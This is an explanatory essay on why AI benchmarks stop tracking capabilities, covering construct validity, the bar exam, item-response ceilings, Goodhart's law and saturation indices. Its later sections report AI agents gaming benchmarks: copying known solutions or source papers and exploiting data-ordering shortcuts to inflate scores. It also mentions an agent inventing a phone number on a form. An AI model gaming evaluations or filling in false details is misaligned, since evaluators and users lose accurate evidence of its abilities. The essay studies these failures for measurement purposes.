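# When AI Benchmarks Stop Tracking a Capability as It Takes New Forms

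## What does a benchmark stand in for, and what is a successor form?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. GSM8K, one of the best known, consists of grade-school math word problems. The model writes a short answer to each problem, a program checks whether it matches the correct one, and the score is the share of answers that match. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, buyers consult them, and policy analysts cite them as evidence of how fast the field is advancing.

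People who read a model's score on school math problems usually want to know about an ability, such as mathematical reasoning, and few of them need the problems solved. The score is a proxy for that ability, which nobody can measure directly. A proxy can track an ability well for years and then stop, and one way this happens is that the ability takes a new form while the test stays the same. Language models that once answered single questions now work for hours with tools, sometimes in large groups. People may call all of that "coding" or "legal reasoning", and an older test will still yield a score for every new model. Whether the score means what it used to mean depends on what people take it to stand for.

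### Measuring what nobody can observe

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces benchmarking to the 1960s, when buyers used standard programs to choose between computers. In the 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored shared tests of speech recognition and machine translation, with public training data, a list of competitors and a referee to score the results. The task in these tests was nearly the same as the goal, since a system that transcribed the test recordings well was a good transcriber. By contrast, researchers took high scores on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, as general progress in vision, and high scores on GLUE, a set of English sentence tasks, as general progress in understanding language.

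Raji and colleagues object that no dataset can support that reading. GLUE's makers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and dropped many for practical reasons such as licensing or awkward formats. The remaining handful of tasks used single sentences or sentence pairs and did not systematically cover negation or what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Yet in January 2021 Microsoft presented an above-human score on SuperGLUE, the follow-up to GLUE, as a milestone toward general AI. Raji and colleagues would reserve benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks and study broad abilities by other means, such as error analysis and adversarial testing.

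Psychologists had met the same difficulty decades earlier with intelligence and anxiety. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) calls such a quality a construct, meaning an attribute that psychologists postulate and assume is reflected in test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the attribute it is said to measure. No one can compare the test with the attribute directly, so the evidence has to come from whether its scores relate to other things as expected. In the paper's example, a test of proneness to anxiety correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class. Each result makes the interpretation more credible, including the lack of correlation with social class. People came to trust thermometers in a similar way. They first judged temperature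 by touch, then noticed that mercury expanded as things felt hotter, and eventually trusted the thermometer over touch because its readings fitted so many other observations.

Applied to language models, the method would require benchmarks of mathematical reasoning to agree with one another (convergent validity) and to agree less with tests of other things (discriminant validity), as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains. Few benchmark makers have done this sort of work. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts selected and coded these papers after 46,114 papers from six leading conferences had been filtered by keyword and then with a language model. Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the ability they tested, but nearly half of the definitions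 were contested. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

These counts depend on the reviewers' judgement. One reviewer coded most of the papers, and agreement was moderate on the 46 that two people read. The sample also stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies published on their own. Still, if almost half of peer-reviewed benchmarks come with no argument for their validity, a reader who wants to extend a score beyond the tested tasks often has no basis for doing so.

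### Forms and successor forms

A *form* of a capability is one way of exercising a named ability. It depends partly on the kind of task, its length, the available tools and who works together. A *successor form* is a later form of the same named capability that makes demands the earlier tests did not. The term is not standard. Researchers discuss the issue under construct validity, generalisation and predictive validity (how well a score forecasts performance on something measured later or elsewhere).

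Software provides a short series of examples. In the first, a programmer pastes in a faulty function, and the model identifies the fault in a single reply. The prompt contains all the information the model needs.

The same model can also work as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Developing the app cost $25 out of a total of about $1,000, and nearly all the rest was spent on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The agent also had to sign the app, release a privacy policy and fill in Apple's forms. It succeeded, but a person had to step in when it lost track of where certain credentials were, and it invented a phone number for the review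 form. Neither mistake could occur on a test made up of single-answer questions.

Programming can also be divided among a team of agents. One project that Kapoor and colleagues survey coordinated hundreds of agents to write a million-line web browser. A person or an agent must then divide the work, keep the parts compatible and catch one agent's error before others build on it. Skill at writing each part does not guarantee skill at this coordination, even though the ability is still called programming.

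A proxy *tracks* a capability when differences in score correspond to differences in the capability among the models being compared. Tracking depends on which models those are, because a test may rank weak models correctly but fail to rank frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. A test may also track one form of a capability but not the next form it takes.

### Too easy, wrong, or out of date

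When a benchmark score plateaus, people say the test is too easy, it measures the wrong thing, or the capability has changed. They often treat these as one complaint, although each calls for a different fix. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) relays a small experiment in which a group of law professors gave their spring 2025 final exams to OpenAI's model o3 and graded it on the same curve as their students. Its marks ranged from A+ to B. A year later, the newer GPT-5.5 earned A+ to B+ and by some measures did worse than o3.

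The newer model may have improved little, or the exams may have failed to measure its improvement. They may have been too easy, since a model that already has an A+ cannot score higher. Harder questions would help with that, although GPT-5.5 also got a B+, so at least one exam left room for a higher mark. The marks may instead have depended on something other than legal reasoning, such as points that a professor emphasized in class and the models never received. Harder questions would not help then, and the professors would need other tasks or another way of grading. Bean and colleagues describe a clearer case of this problem in mathematics. If a benchmark reuses questions from a calculator-free exam, the numbers in them were chosen for easy arithmetic, so its scores would not predict how well a model handles large numbers. A third possibility is that the newer model improved mostly at long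 research with tools, which a written exam does not test. The exam could then remain a fair measure of answering exam questions, but only a test in the newer form would measure the gain.

We can't tell which of these readings is right from eight grades a year, or from an average over many more. On October 1, 2026, Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026) listed the top three models on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, at 88.56%, 88.51% and 88.30%. A benchmark is saturated when the best models are near its ceiling and can no longer be told apart. LegalBench is saturated if most of the remaining errors come from faulty questions, but not if they come from hard ones. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that only the answers to individual questions can settle such matters, and that evaluators routinely discard these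 answers once they have the average.

### Is a successor form simply another capability?

One could object that if publishing an app requires things that answering a question does not, then it is a different capability, and nobody should have expected a test of answers to measure it. On this view, the old proxy never failed, and people have just started to care about a different capability.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the field lacks a rigorous conception of a capability. It offers one candidate definition, *f*|<sub>A</sub> ≈ *g*, which means that model *f* behaves approximately like the desired function *g* on the set of inputs A. Under this definition, every claim about a capability has to specify the inputs it covers. If A is a set of exam questions and B is a set of client matters that take weeks, a high score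 on A supports a claim about A, and failure on B does not refute that claim.

Cronbach and Meehl also permit this move. An investigator whose prediction fails may conclude that the test is bad, or may keep the test and split the construct, for instance into two types of anxiety. But a new body of data must support the split. Otherwise, anyone could defend any test after a failed prediction by claiming that it had measured something narrower all along.

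Their paper also contains the better answer, which is that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." An employer who gives applicants a test with blocks cares only about the work that the score may predict. So the inference that users draw from the score needs examining. Suppose they take a higher score to mean that a model will do better at the work they have in mind, but this work has moved to a successor form, and differences in score no longer match differences in performance on that form. The proxy has then failed for those users, however many capabilities one counts. It has not failed if they concluded only that the model does well on the tested tasks.

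In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, Roig (2025) of Kamiwaza AI tested 35 model configurations, nearly all of them openly downloadable models, on about 170,000 office chores such as pulling figures out of spreadsheets and databases. Rankings on traditional benchmarks predicted the results poorly, and newer Llama and Qwen models did not always beat their predecessors. A firm that used the traditional rankings to choose a model for such chores risked choosing poorly, whether one describes the benchmarks and the chores as testing one capability or two.

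### The bar exam as evidence of legal competence

Law graduates in the United States generally must pass a bar exam to practise law. Many states use the Uniform Bar Exam, in which 200 multiple-choice questions make up half the score and written exercises make up the other half. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored around the top 10% of test takers on the exam, and readers drew several conclusions from that figure.

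The most literal interpretation of GPT-4's bar exam result was that it had outscored nine in ten candidates. That claim was doubtful for reasons unrelated to a capability taking new forms. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found no official basis for the percentile and showed that it matched charts from a February sitting, when most candidates are people who failed in July. The estimate falls to about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates. Among those who passed, it is about the 48th overall and the 15th on the essays.

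A second conclusion, that the model knew a good deal of law, is better supported. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but found fault with the grading of the written part. Newer models miss few such multiple-choice questions. *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026), a press release from Descrybe, which sells a rival product, reports that three general-purpose models each got between 13 and 23 of 200 questions wrong.

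The conclusion that mattered most to the profession was that a model that passes the bar exam can do a lawyer's work. Even for people, exam results are only weakly related to performance in practice. Nevada Lawyer (2023) reported on a study that compared new lawyers' exam results with ratings of their effectiveness. The relation was positive but negligible, except that judges' ratings correlated modestly with the written parts. A sample of admitted lawyers contains hardly anyone who would have failed, which tends to shrink any correlation, so the study provides little evidence about how well the exam keeps out incompetent lawyers. The exam's defenders claim that this is its purpose. An article in The Bar Examiner grants that passing does not guarantee success in practice but holds that a lack of competence would put clients at risk.

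A minimum standard like this works for graduates partly because those who pass have usually also studied for years and can do ordinary things like look up a case or question a client. Nobody had shown that a language model that passes can do those things too. Martínez adds that GPT-4 in effect took a closed-book exam as an open-book one, because it had absorbed so much text in training.

Agents have since widened the gap. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) observes that most legal benchmarks set static, single-turn tasks and generally do not measure whether an agent can produce a complete research answer from primary authority (the statutes and decisions themselves). To do that, the agent has to find, check and combine the authorities. The Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company, goes further. As *Parthenon Law* (2026) describes it, the agent receives a client matter with a large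 set of documents and must hand in finished work, which earns credit only if it satisfies every point on the grading list.

By the test of inference, the bar exam was a fair proxy for legal knowledge and a poor one for professional competence. Its weakness as a proxy for competence existed from the start, so successor forms did not cause it. The new form weakened a more modest inference. In 2023 people mostly typed in a legal question and read the reply, which is fairly close to what the exam requires, so a better exam score was some reason to expect better replies. The score is much weaker evidence about an agent that has to work through a client's files.

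### Where the objection still holds

Someone who reads a score only as a record of the tested tasks loses no information when a new form arrives. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) takes this view of its own exams. It has begun to replace its Uniform Bar Exam with its NextGen version, and its *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* warns readers not to compare scores across the two.

The objection can also be factually correct. If scores on two forms do not move together across many models, after accounting for newer models' general improvement on everything, there is no evidence for treating the forms as one capability, and it makes sense to split it in two. A low correlation alone does not settle this, because either test may be flawed.

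Cizek (2015) argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that the word "validity" has covered two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and the support for what people do with it. On that view, GPT-4's exam score can keep its meaning even when a particular use of it is no longer justified, and saying "the proxy failed" blurs the two. The distinction is worth keeping, though it doesn't help a law firm that used the score to choose an agent. It matters most when a benchmark's makers never said what the score was for, because there is then no stated inference to check and readers can disagree about whether the test has failed.

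## How does a score come apart from the capability?

A benchmark can stop tracking a capability in four ways. The best models can reach the top of the scale. The capability's new form can require something the test never did. Developers can optimise for the test, or models can score well in ways nobody intended. Obstacles in the test can make capable models fail.

| Mechanism | Signature in the data | Effect |
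|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Scores bunch near the maximum, and harder questions of the same kind separate the models again | The test is blind to further gains |
| Missing demand | Models with equal scores differ widely on the new form, and harder questions of the old kind do not reveal why | The test is blind to the new demand |
| Shortcut | The score falls when someone replaces the questions or closes the unintended path | The score overstates the capability |
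| Obstacle | The score jumps when someone removes the obstacle, although the model is the same | The score understates the capability |

When an average stops rising, the changes in the middle column can help show whether the cause is a ceiling, a missing demand or an obstacle.

### The ceiling

Educational testers describe the ceiling with a model of a single question. In its two-parameter form, the probability of a correct answer is

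P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, P is 50%. The parameter a, called discrimination, sets how steeply P rises around that point.

The slope of the curve is aP(1 − P), which is largest at 50% and shrinks toward zero as P approaches 100%. When a = 1, a model that improves from half a unit below a question's difficulty to half a unit above it raises its chance of a correct answer from 38% to 62%, while a model that improves from five units above to six raises it from 99.3% to 99.8%. Over 164 such questions, the first improvement adds about 40 correct answers and the second adds less than one.

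Random variation in the score also shrinks near the top, but not fast enough to make up for the flat slope. Fisher information, which equals a²P(1 − P) in this model, accounts for both and measures how precisely a question can estimate a test taker's ability. Together, the 164 questions estimate ability with a standard error of about 0.16 units for an AI model at their level and about 0.96 units for one five units above it.

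Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted this model to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. They then simulated a training run on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. The most informative questions were very easy ones early in the run and very hard ones at the end. As models improve, a benchmark with questions of mixed difficulty therefore gradually stops distinguishing between them. Its headroom, the range of ability above today's best models that it can still measure, depends on how many of its hard questions are sound. Hofmann and colleagues found that many questions with low discrimination had wrong answer keys. Such questions can remain unsolved for years without providing any information about the best models.

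*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) reports that Fisher information was close to zero for a large share of benchmark questions, especially for the weakest and strongest models. Part of the problem came from treating each question's estimated difficulty as exact. Most of it disappeared when the calculation averaged over plausible difficulties instead. So an evaluator who discards every question that looks uninformative may lose some that could still separate strong models.

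The formula also assigns each model a single ability value. Hofmann and colleagues estimated a separate value for each of their six benchmarks because a single value fit the data worse. If a new form of a capability depends on a different skill, such as noticing one's own mistakes, adding harder questions of the old kind extends the scale without measuring that skill.

### Small differences per step, large ones per task

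Suppose one model gets 99% of single steps right and another gets 99.9%. On a test of 164 single-step questions, the length of the early coding benchmark HumanEval, the weaker model will make 1.6 errors on average and the stronger one 0.2, so a typical result is 162 correct against 164. If two equally good models made two errors in total, the same model would make both about half the time, so this result is hardly evidence of a difference. A test would need roughly a thousand questions to detect a difference this small reliably.

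Yet the models differ widely in ability. With a = 1, the gap is 2.3 units under the item model, so they would score 24% and 76% on questions whose difficulty is midway between their abilities.

On a 500-step task where any error causes failure, a model that completes each step with probability p, independently of the others, succeeds with probability p^500. That is about 0.7% for the weaker model and 61% for the stronger.

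Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this arithmetic around. The number of steps that a model can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At s = 50%, our two models manage about 69 and 693 steps. Cutting the better model's error rate by another factor of ten would add only 0.09 percentage points to its single-step score, but would again multiply the number of steps by ten. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can make progress seem to slow down while the length of tasks models can complete grows quickly.

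The arithmetic assumes that models never recover from an error. If the 99% model repairs nine of every ten errors before they do harm, only 0.1% of its steps end in a lasting error, and it completes the 500-step task 61% of the time, as often as the 99.9% model that repairs nothing. Two models with identical 99% scores could therefore succeed on 0.7% and 61% of such tasks, and a million single-step questions would not distinguish them. A bigger test can separate models that score near the ceiling, but detecting a difference in recovery requires a test that includes errors and a chance to fix them.

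Steps may also depend on one another. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked them to keep a running total of the matching numbers. The task required only looking up and adding. All the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had kept an error-free total in fewer than half of its runs, and its accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

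To find out why, the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors a model's record contained, the more it made at turn 100, even if it had over 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. If the effect steadily raised the error rate of our 99.9% model from 0.1% to 1% over the 500 steps, its chance of success would drop from 61% to about 6%.

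Sinha and colleagues also found large differences among the leading models of 2025 when they tested how many words each could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Adding up numbers is an artificial task, and the researchers say doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

### Does the risk of failure rise or fall during a task?

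Evidence from more realistic tasks is harder to interpret. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) examined results from METR, which tests how long a task AI agents can complete. He found that a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve. With such a risk, doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, where failing any one can mean failing the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

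He changed his mind in February 2026. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* draws on an analysis by Gus Hamilton that allows the risk of failure to change over time. Success on a task of length t becomes exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the overall time scale. The risk is constant if k = 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. If our two models keep their 50% points at 69 and 693 steps but k is 0.6, their success rates on 500 steps become about 10% and 57%, so the stronger model is still far ahead, but the weaker one no longer fails almost every time.

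A curve across many tasks can look this way even if the risk never falls within any of them. Suppose half the tasks carry a 2% risk of failure per step and the other half carry 0.1%. At the start, the average risk is 1.05%. After 100 steps, most attempts at the hard tasks have failed, so 87% of the remaining attempts are on easy tasks and the average risk has fallen to 0.34%. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

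*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like those METR fits cannot rule out a risk of failure that rises during each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help detect such a rise. If the risk per minute is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice on a 30-minute task as to succeed once on an equally demanding 60-minute task. If the risk rises, the agent is less likely to succeed on the 60-minute task than to succeed twice on the 30-minute one.

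Zhao applied this idea to two releases of METR's data. In the older one, the results for all five frontier models were evidence against a constant or falling risk. In the newer one, three of the five models with suitable runs gave the same result in the main comparison, but none of ten did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The method relies on assumptions that we can't check with these data, and longer tasks may simply be harder per minute. So we don't yet know whether an agent's risk rises or falls as it works. The formula p^n shows why small differences near the ceiling can matter, but it isn't a reliable way to predict an agent's success on a real project.

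### Goodhart's law and the extremal case

The explanations so far don't require anyone to aim at the score, but developers do try to raise benchmark scores, and Goodhart's law describes what can happen when they do. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this can happen. They write G for the goal and M for the measured proxy, and consider someone who keeps only the cases where M is high.

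*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If the score M equals the capability G plus a random error, selecting for a high M also selects for lucky errors. If capability and error are normally distributed and vary equally across models, a model that scores ten points above average is, on average, five points above average in capability. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest variant to deal with, because one can discount high scores in advance.

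The harm from noise depends on how the errors are distributed. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors have only a weak effect. But if extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, M and G can be negatively correlated among the top scorers. This result does not apply directly to benchmark scores, because they have a maximum. Something similar could still happen if a few weak models memorised the answers and took the top places on a leaderboard.

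*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not raise the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, after which the scores on two tests correlate less with each other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Longer answers may be better on average because they contain more information, but a system that learns to reward length will get longer answers that are no better.

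In *adversarial* Goodhart, another party manipulates the proxy to serve its own goals. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this variant out because its models were not powerful enough to manipulate the proxy, but warned that later systems might be.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection leads into a region where the old relation between M and G no longer holds. Sometimes the relation was only an approximation that worked well enough for the cases people had seen. In other cases, the relation itself changes at some point. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Someone who learned in ordinary weather how its readings relate to storm damage would badly underestimate the damage from a hurricane.

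The extremal variant fits successor forms best because it requires neither luck nor cheating. People learned what a coding score meant by watching earlier models write short pieces of code, and they now apply that understanding to agents on long projects, where recovery and coordination matter more. *Embedded Agency* compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation. It adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as a system scales up.

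Goodhart's law does not fit every case, because Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a result of optimisation. Some new forms of a capability do arise from optimisation, since developers push scores up and people then give the more capable models longer work. Others arise because a company gives an existing model a browser or lets several copies work together. The old score can then stop tracking the capability even if nobody tried to raise it, so keeping a benchmark secret from developers would not be enough to protect it.

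### Reaching the score by another path

Optimisation for a test often begins during training. Kapoor and colleagues point out that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to train on, and that some platforms now serve both purposes. Training data may also contain test questions or close paraphrases, a problem called contamination. Even without contamination, training can reward habits that help only on the test. A model that always guesses will score better on multiple-choice medical questions than one that admits uncertainty, but its guesses may harm patients.

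Agents have a further way to raise a score, because they can search for files, public solutions and weaknesses in the grading program while they work. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, therefore treat a benchmark as a whole protocol. In their account, it has four parts:

P = {E, I, S, V}

E is the agent's environment, and I is the flow of information, including what the agent can see and what feedback it gets. S is the scoring rule. V is verification, meaning evidence that the agent earned its points in a way that fits the claim about its capability. Most benchmarks focus on tasks and scoring, but a score supports a claim about a capability only if the protocol keeps that capability necessary for success.

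Shao and colleagues look for a chain of three steps, which they call Expose, Exploit and Mislead. The protocol leaves a shortcut open, the agent uses it, and the score then overstates the capability. In one task, the agent was supposed to search for the shortest fixed sequence of comparisons that sorts 16 inputs. It wrote down a publicly known solution with 60 comparisons and received full credit, although its record contained no sign of a search.

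A score can be accurate even when a shortcut is available. On another task, the expected results were in a folder the agent could access, but it ignored them and wrote a working program. An agent can also get a wrong score without trying to cheat. One agent read a book chapter and stopped without writing the required summary, and the grader gave the empty submission full marks. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a similar case in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline-booking tasks.

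To measure the damage, Shao and colleagues subtract the score that a model gets without the shortcut from the score it gets with it. They call this the Mislead gap:

G = S<sub>exploit</sub> − S<sub>intended</sub>

In one test of causal discovery, the program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. An agent that relied on this order raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639 without having to work out which variable caused which. In all five cases with a suitable comparison, the inflation was between 0.45 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. These cases show how large the inflation can get but don't establish its typical size.

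They also had a language model examine 2,385 records of agents working on 15 benchmarks. On Frontier Science, a set of research problems, the model flagged 67% of the records, mostly because the agent had found the source paper and copied its solution. All of these records came from successful attempts, so the share among all attempts would be lower. In a hand-checked sample, the model was right about 29 of the 31 records it flagged, and it missed nine that it should have flagged.

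The audit's other high figure, 67% of tasks on the engineering benchmark AutoLab, needs more caution because it counts tasks with an open shortcut, including several that the agent completed without using the shortcut. Most other benchmarks had far lower rates, and five had a rate of zero. The coding test SWE-bench Verified had a rate of 22%, in a sample chosen because it looked suspicious.

Frontier Science was supposed to measure whether a model can derive an answer. Good researchers also look up papers, so a score earned that way is useful to someone who wants an assistant that finds known answers, but it is a poor predictor of performance on unsolved problems. The same questions could have supported that prediction for a model without a browser. By giving models tools, developers changed what the questions measure, although the wording and scoring rule stayed the same. Shao and colleagues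 add that better search and planning help agents find shortcuts as well as solve tasks. A protocol that was sound for last year's models therefore needs to be checked again with this year's.

### Obstacles that hold scores down

Benchmark scores can also understate a capability. Kapoor and colleagues list agents that fail because they meet a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out), hit a request limit, or get stuck on a badly built button. Shao and colleagues found an AutoLab task whose configuration file contradicted itself in a way that could force a score of zero whatever the agent did. In such cases a person can remove the obstacle and run the same model again, and if the score jumps, the model could already do the task.

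Faults in a benchmark account for a larger share of a model's failures as the model improves. If faults block every model on a tenth of the tasks, a model that fails half of the remaining tasks scores 45%, and the faults account for 18% of its failures. A model that fails only 2% of the remaining tasks scores 88%, and the faults account for 85% of its failures. Scores then stop rising well below 100%, and the best models become hard to tell apart. This is called stagnation, and it looks like a limit of the models to anyone who sees only the average score.

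A small budget can also keep a model from showing the best it can do. Elicitation is the effort to draw out that performance through prompts, tools and spending. Anthropic's experiment in which Claude agents built a C compiler cost about $20,000, according to Kapoor and colleagues, and nobody could afford to spend that much on each of hundreds of benchmark tasks. Evaluators therefore set low budgets, which may be enough for short answers but too little for an agent that needs days to test and correct its work. A low score is then a fair estimate of what the model can do for that money, but not of its full capability. One response is open-world evaluation, in which people closely study a few long, expensive attempts.

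The same test can overstate an agent's ability on some tasks and understate it on others. Caban describes a study that compared simulated customers with real ones in a benchmark of online retail service. The simulated customers made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. An agent's success rate also varied by up to nine percentage points depending on the simulator.

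Caban proposes multiplying the validity of the tasks, the simulation and the grading, so values of 70%, 80% and 75% give an overall validity of at most 42%. This is a rule of thumb, and Caban could not estimate the grading term for any of the five benchmark set-ups examined. Multiplication also can't represent errors that offset each other. If an agent can truly do 60% of the tasks, but shortcuts add ten points and obstacles remove ten, its score is correct by accident. An evaluator who closes the shortcuts but leaves the obstacles will report 50%, which is less accurate.

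## How common is saturation, and what predicts it?

Ceilings, faulty questions and tight budgets can all leave the best models with similar scores on a benchmark. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to measure how often scores stall. It covered 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, using results from Papers With Code, a public repository. About half had results from three or more dates, and 654 had enough record-setting scores to plot progress over time. Some of those used several metrics, which gave 1,079 curves in all.

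An algorithm then sorted the curves by shape. The largest group contained 460 curves in which the record kept rising. Another 378 curves rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed nearly flat for a long time before they jumped.

About a third of the curves therefore flattened, but we can't tell how many of them had hit a ceiling. Ott and colleagues note that a record can also stop rising because methods have stopped improving or researchers have lost interest in the test. Their method rescaled each curve to run from its lowest result to its highest, so a benchmark stuck at 60% looked the same as one stuck at 99%. The repository, Papers With Code, also had gaps, and a missing record can make a rising curve look flat. From a sample of 365 papers, the researchers estimated that it held about a third of all record-setting results, but the estimate is rough because only 14 of those papers contained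 a record.

Some well-known benchmarks were close to saturation by then. The best ImageNet score was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

### Sixty benchmarks and one index

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied a smaller set of language benchmarks in more detail. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only tests that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and usable leaderboards, then added a few others, such as non-English tests, to fill gaps. The final 60 are mostly tests that developers chose to publicise, so the results don't describe the thousands of little-used benchmarks in the earlier study.

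Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated if its top scores are bunched together near the ceiling, and as stagnated if they are bunched together lower down. To measure the bunching, they compare the first-placed and fifth-placed models on each leaderboard:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE = √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n )

S = exp(−R²)

s₁ and s₅ are the two scores as fractions, and n is the number of questions. SE is the standard error of the gap, which is roughly how much the gap would vary by chance from one set of similar questions to another. S is the saturation index, which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with SE and falls toward 0 as the gap grows. Saturation counts as very low when S is below 0.01, low from 0.01 up to 0.3, moderate from 0.3 up to 0.7, high from 0.7 up to 0.9, and very high at 0.9 or above.

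The textbook formula for SE divides by n, the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n instead, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise appear to have almost no noise. Their formula treats a test with 10,000 questions as if it had 100.

If the best model scores 92% on such a test and the fifth scores 90%, the standard error is 4.0 percentage points. R is then 0.49 and the index is 0.78, which counts as high saturation. With all 10,000 questions in the formula, the standard error shrinks to 0.4 points, R rises to 4.9, and the index is almost zero. The best model answered 200 more questions correctly than the fifth, which is very unlikely to be luck.

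### How far the categories depend on the formula

By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 rated very high. Akhtar and colleagues also tried other settings. When they used the full number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks (11 of 60) stayed in the same category. When they ignored test size, 23.3% did, and when they replaced the fifth-placed model with the third-placed one, 48.3% did.

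The order of the benchmarks was much more stable, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92. The index is therefore a reasonable way to judge whether one benchmark is more saturated than another, but a weak basis for claims about how many are saturated, such as "nearly half."

Akhtar and colleagues add that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring category. They give all the figures needed to redo the calculation for five benchmarks. The five are LiveBench (a mixed set of regularly updated questions), MATH-500 (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming problems), TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions written by experts).

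| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth model | Published index | Index with the full number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | 0.0002 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.0001 |

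All five change category, and three of them move by more than one step. The order barely changes.

The categories also don't match the usual test of whether two scores differ. At 95% confidence, that test requires an R above 1.96, or an index below about 0.02. The paper describes Humanity's Last Exam, with an index of 0.22, as separating models well, but its first and fifth models fail the test under the paper's own formula. MATH-500 would count as having low saturation if the full number of questions were used, but its R of 1.4 is still too low to tell the top models apart.

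There is good reason to assume more noise than the textbook formula allows, because leaderboards often differ in prompts, graders and other settings, and adding questions does not remove the variation this causes. But the square root is a convenient compromise, not an estimate of how large that variation is. Both formulas also treat two models as if they had answered separate sets of questions, although they answer the same ones and usually miss many of the same ones. A question-by-question comparison could therefore detect smaller differences, but it would require the individual answers, which evaluators seldom publish.

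### An index with no term for the ceiling

The formula doesn't measure how close the top score is to the maximum. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the leading model is always at the ceiling and every benchmark meets that part of their definition. They acknowledge that a high index can occur at low scores. LiveBench, which they describe as stagnating, has the highest index in the table with top scores of around 79%. An unknown number of the 29 benchmarks with a high index may therefore have stagnated.

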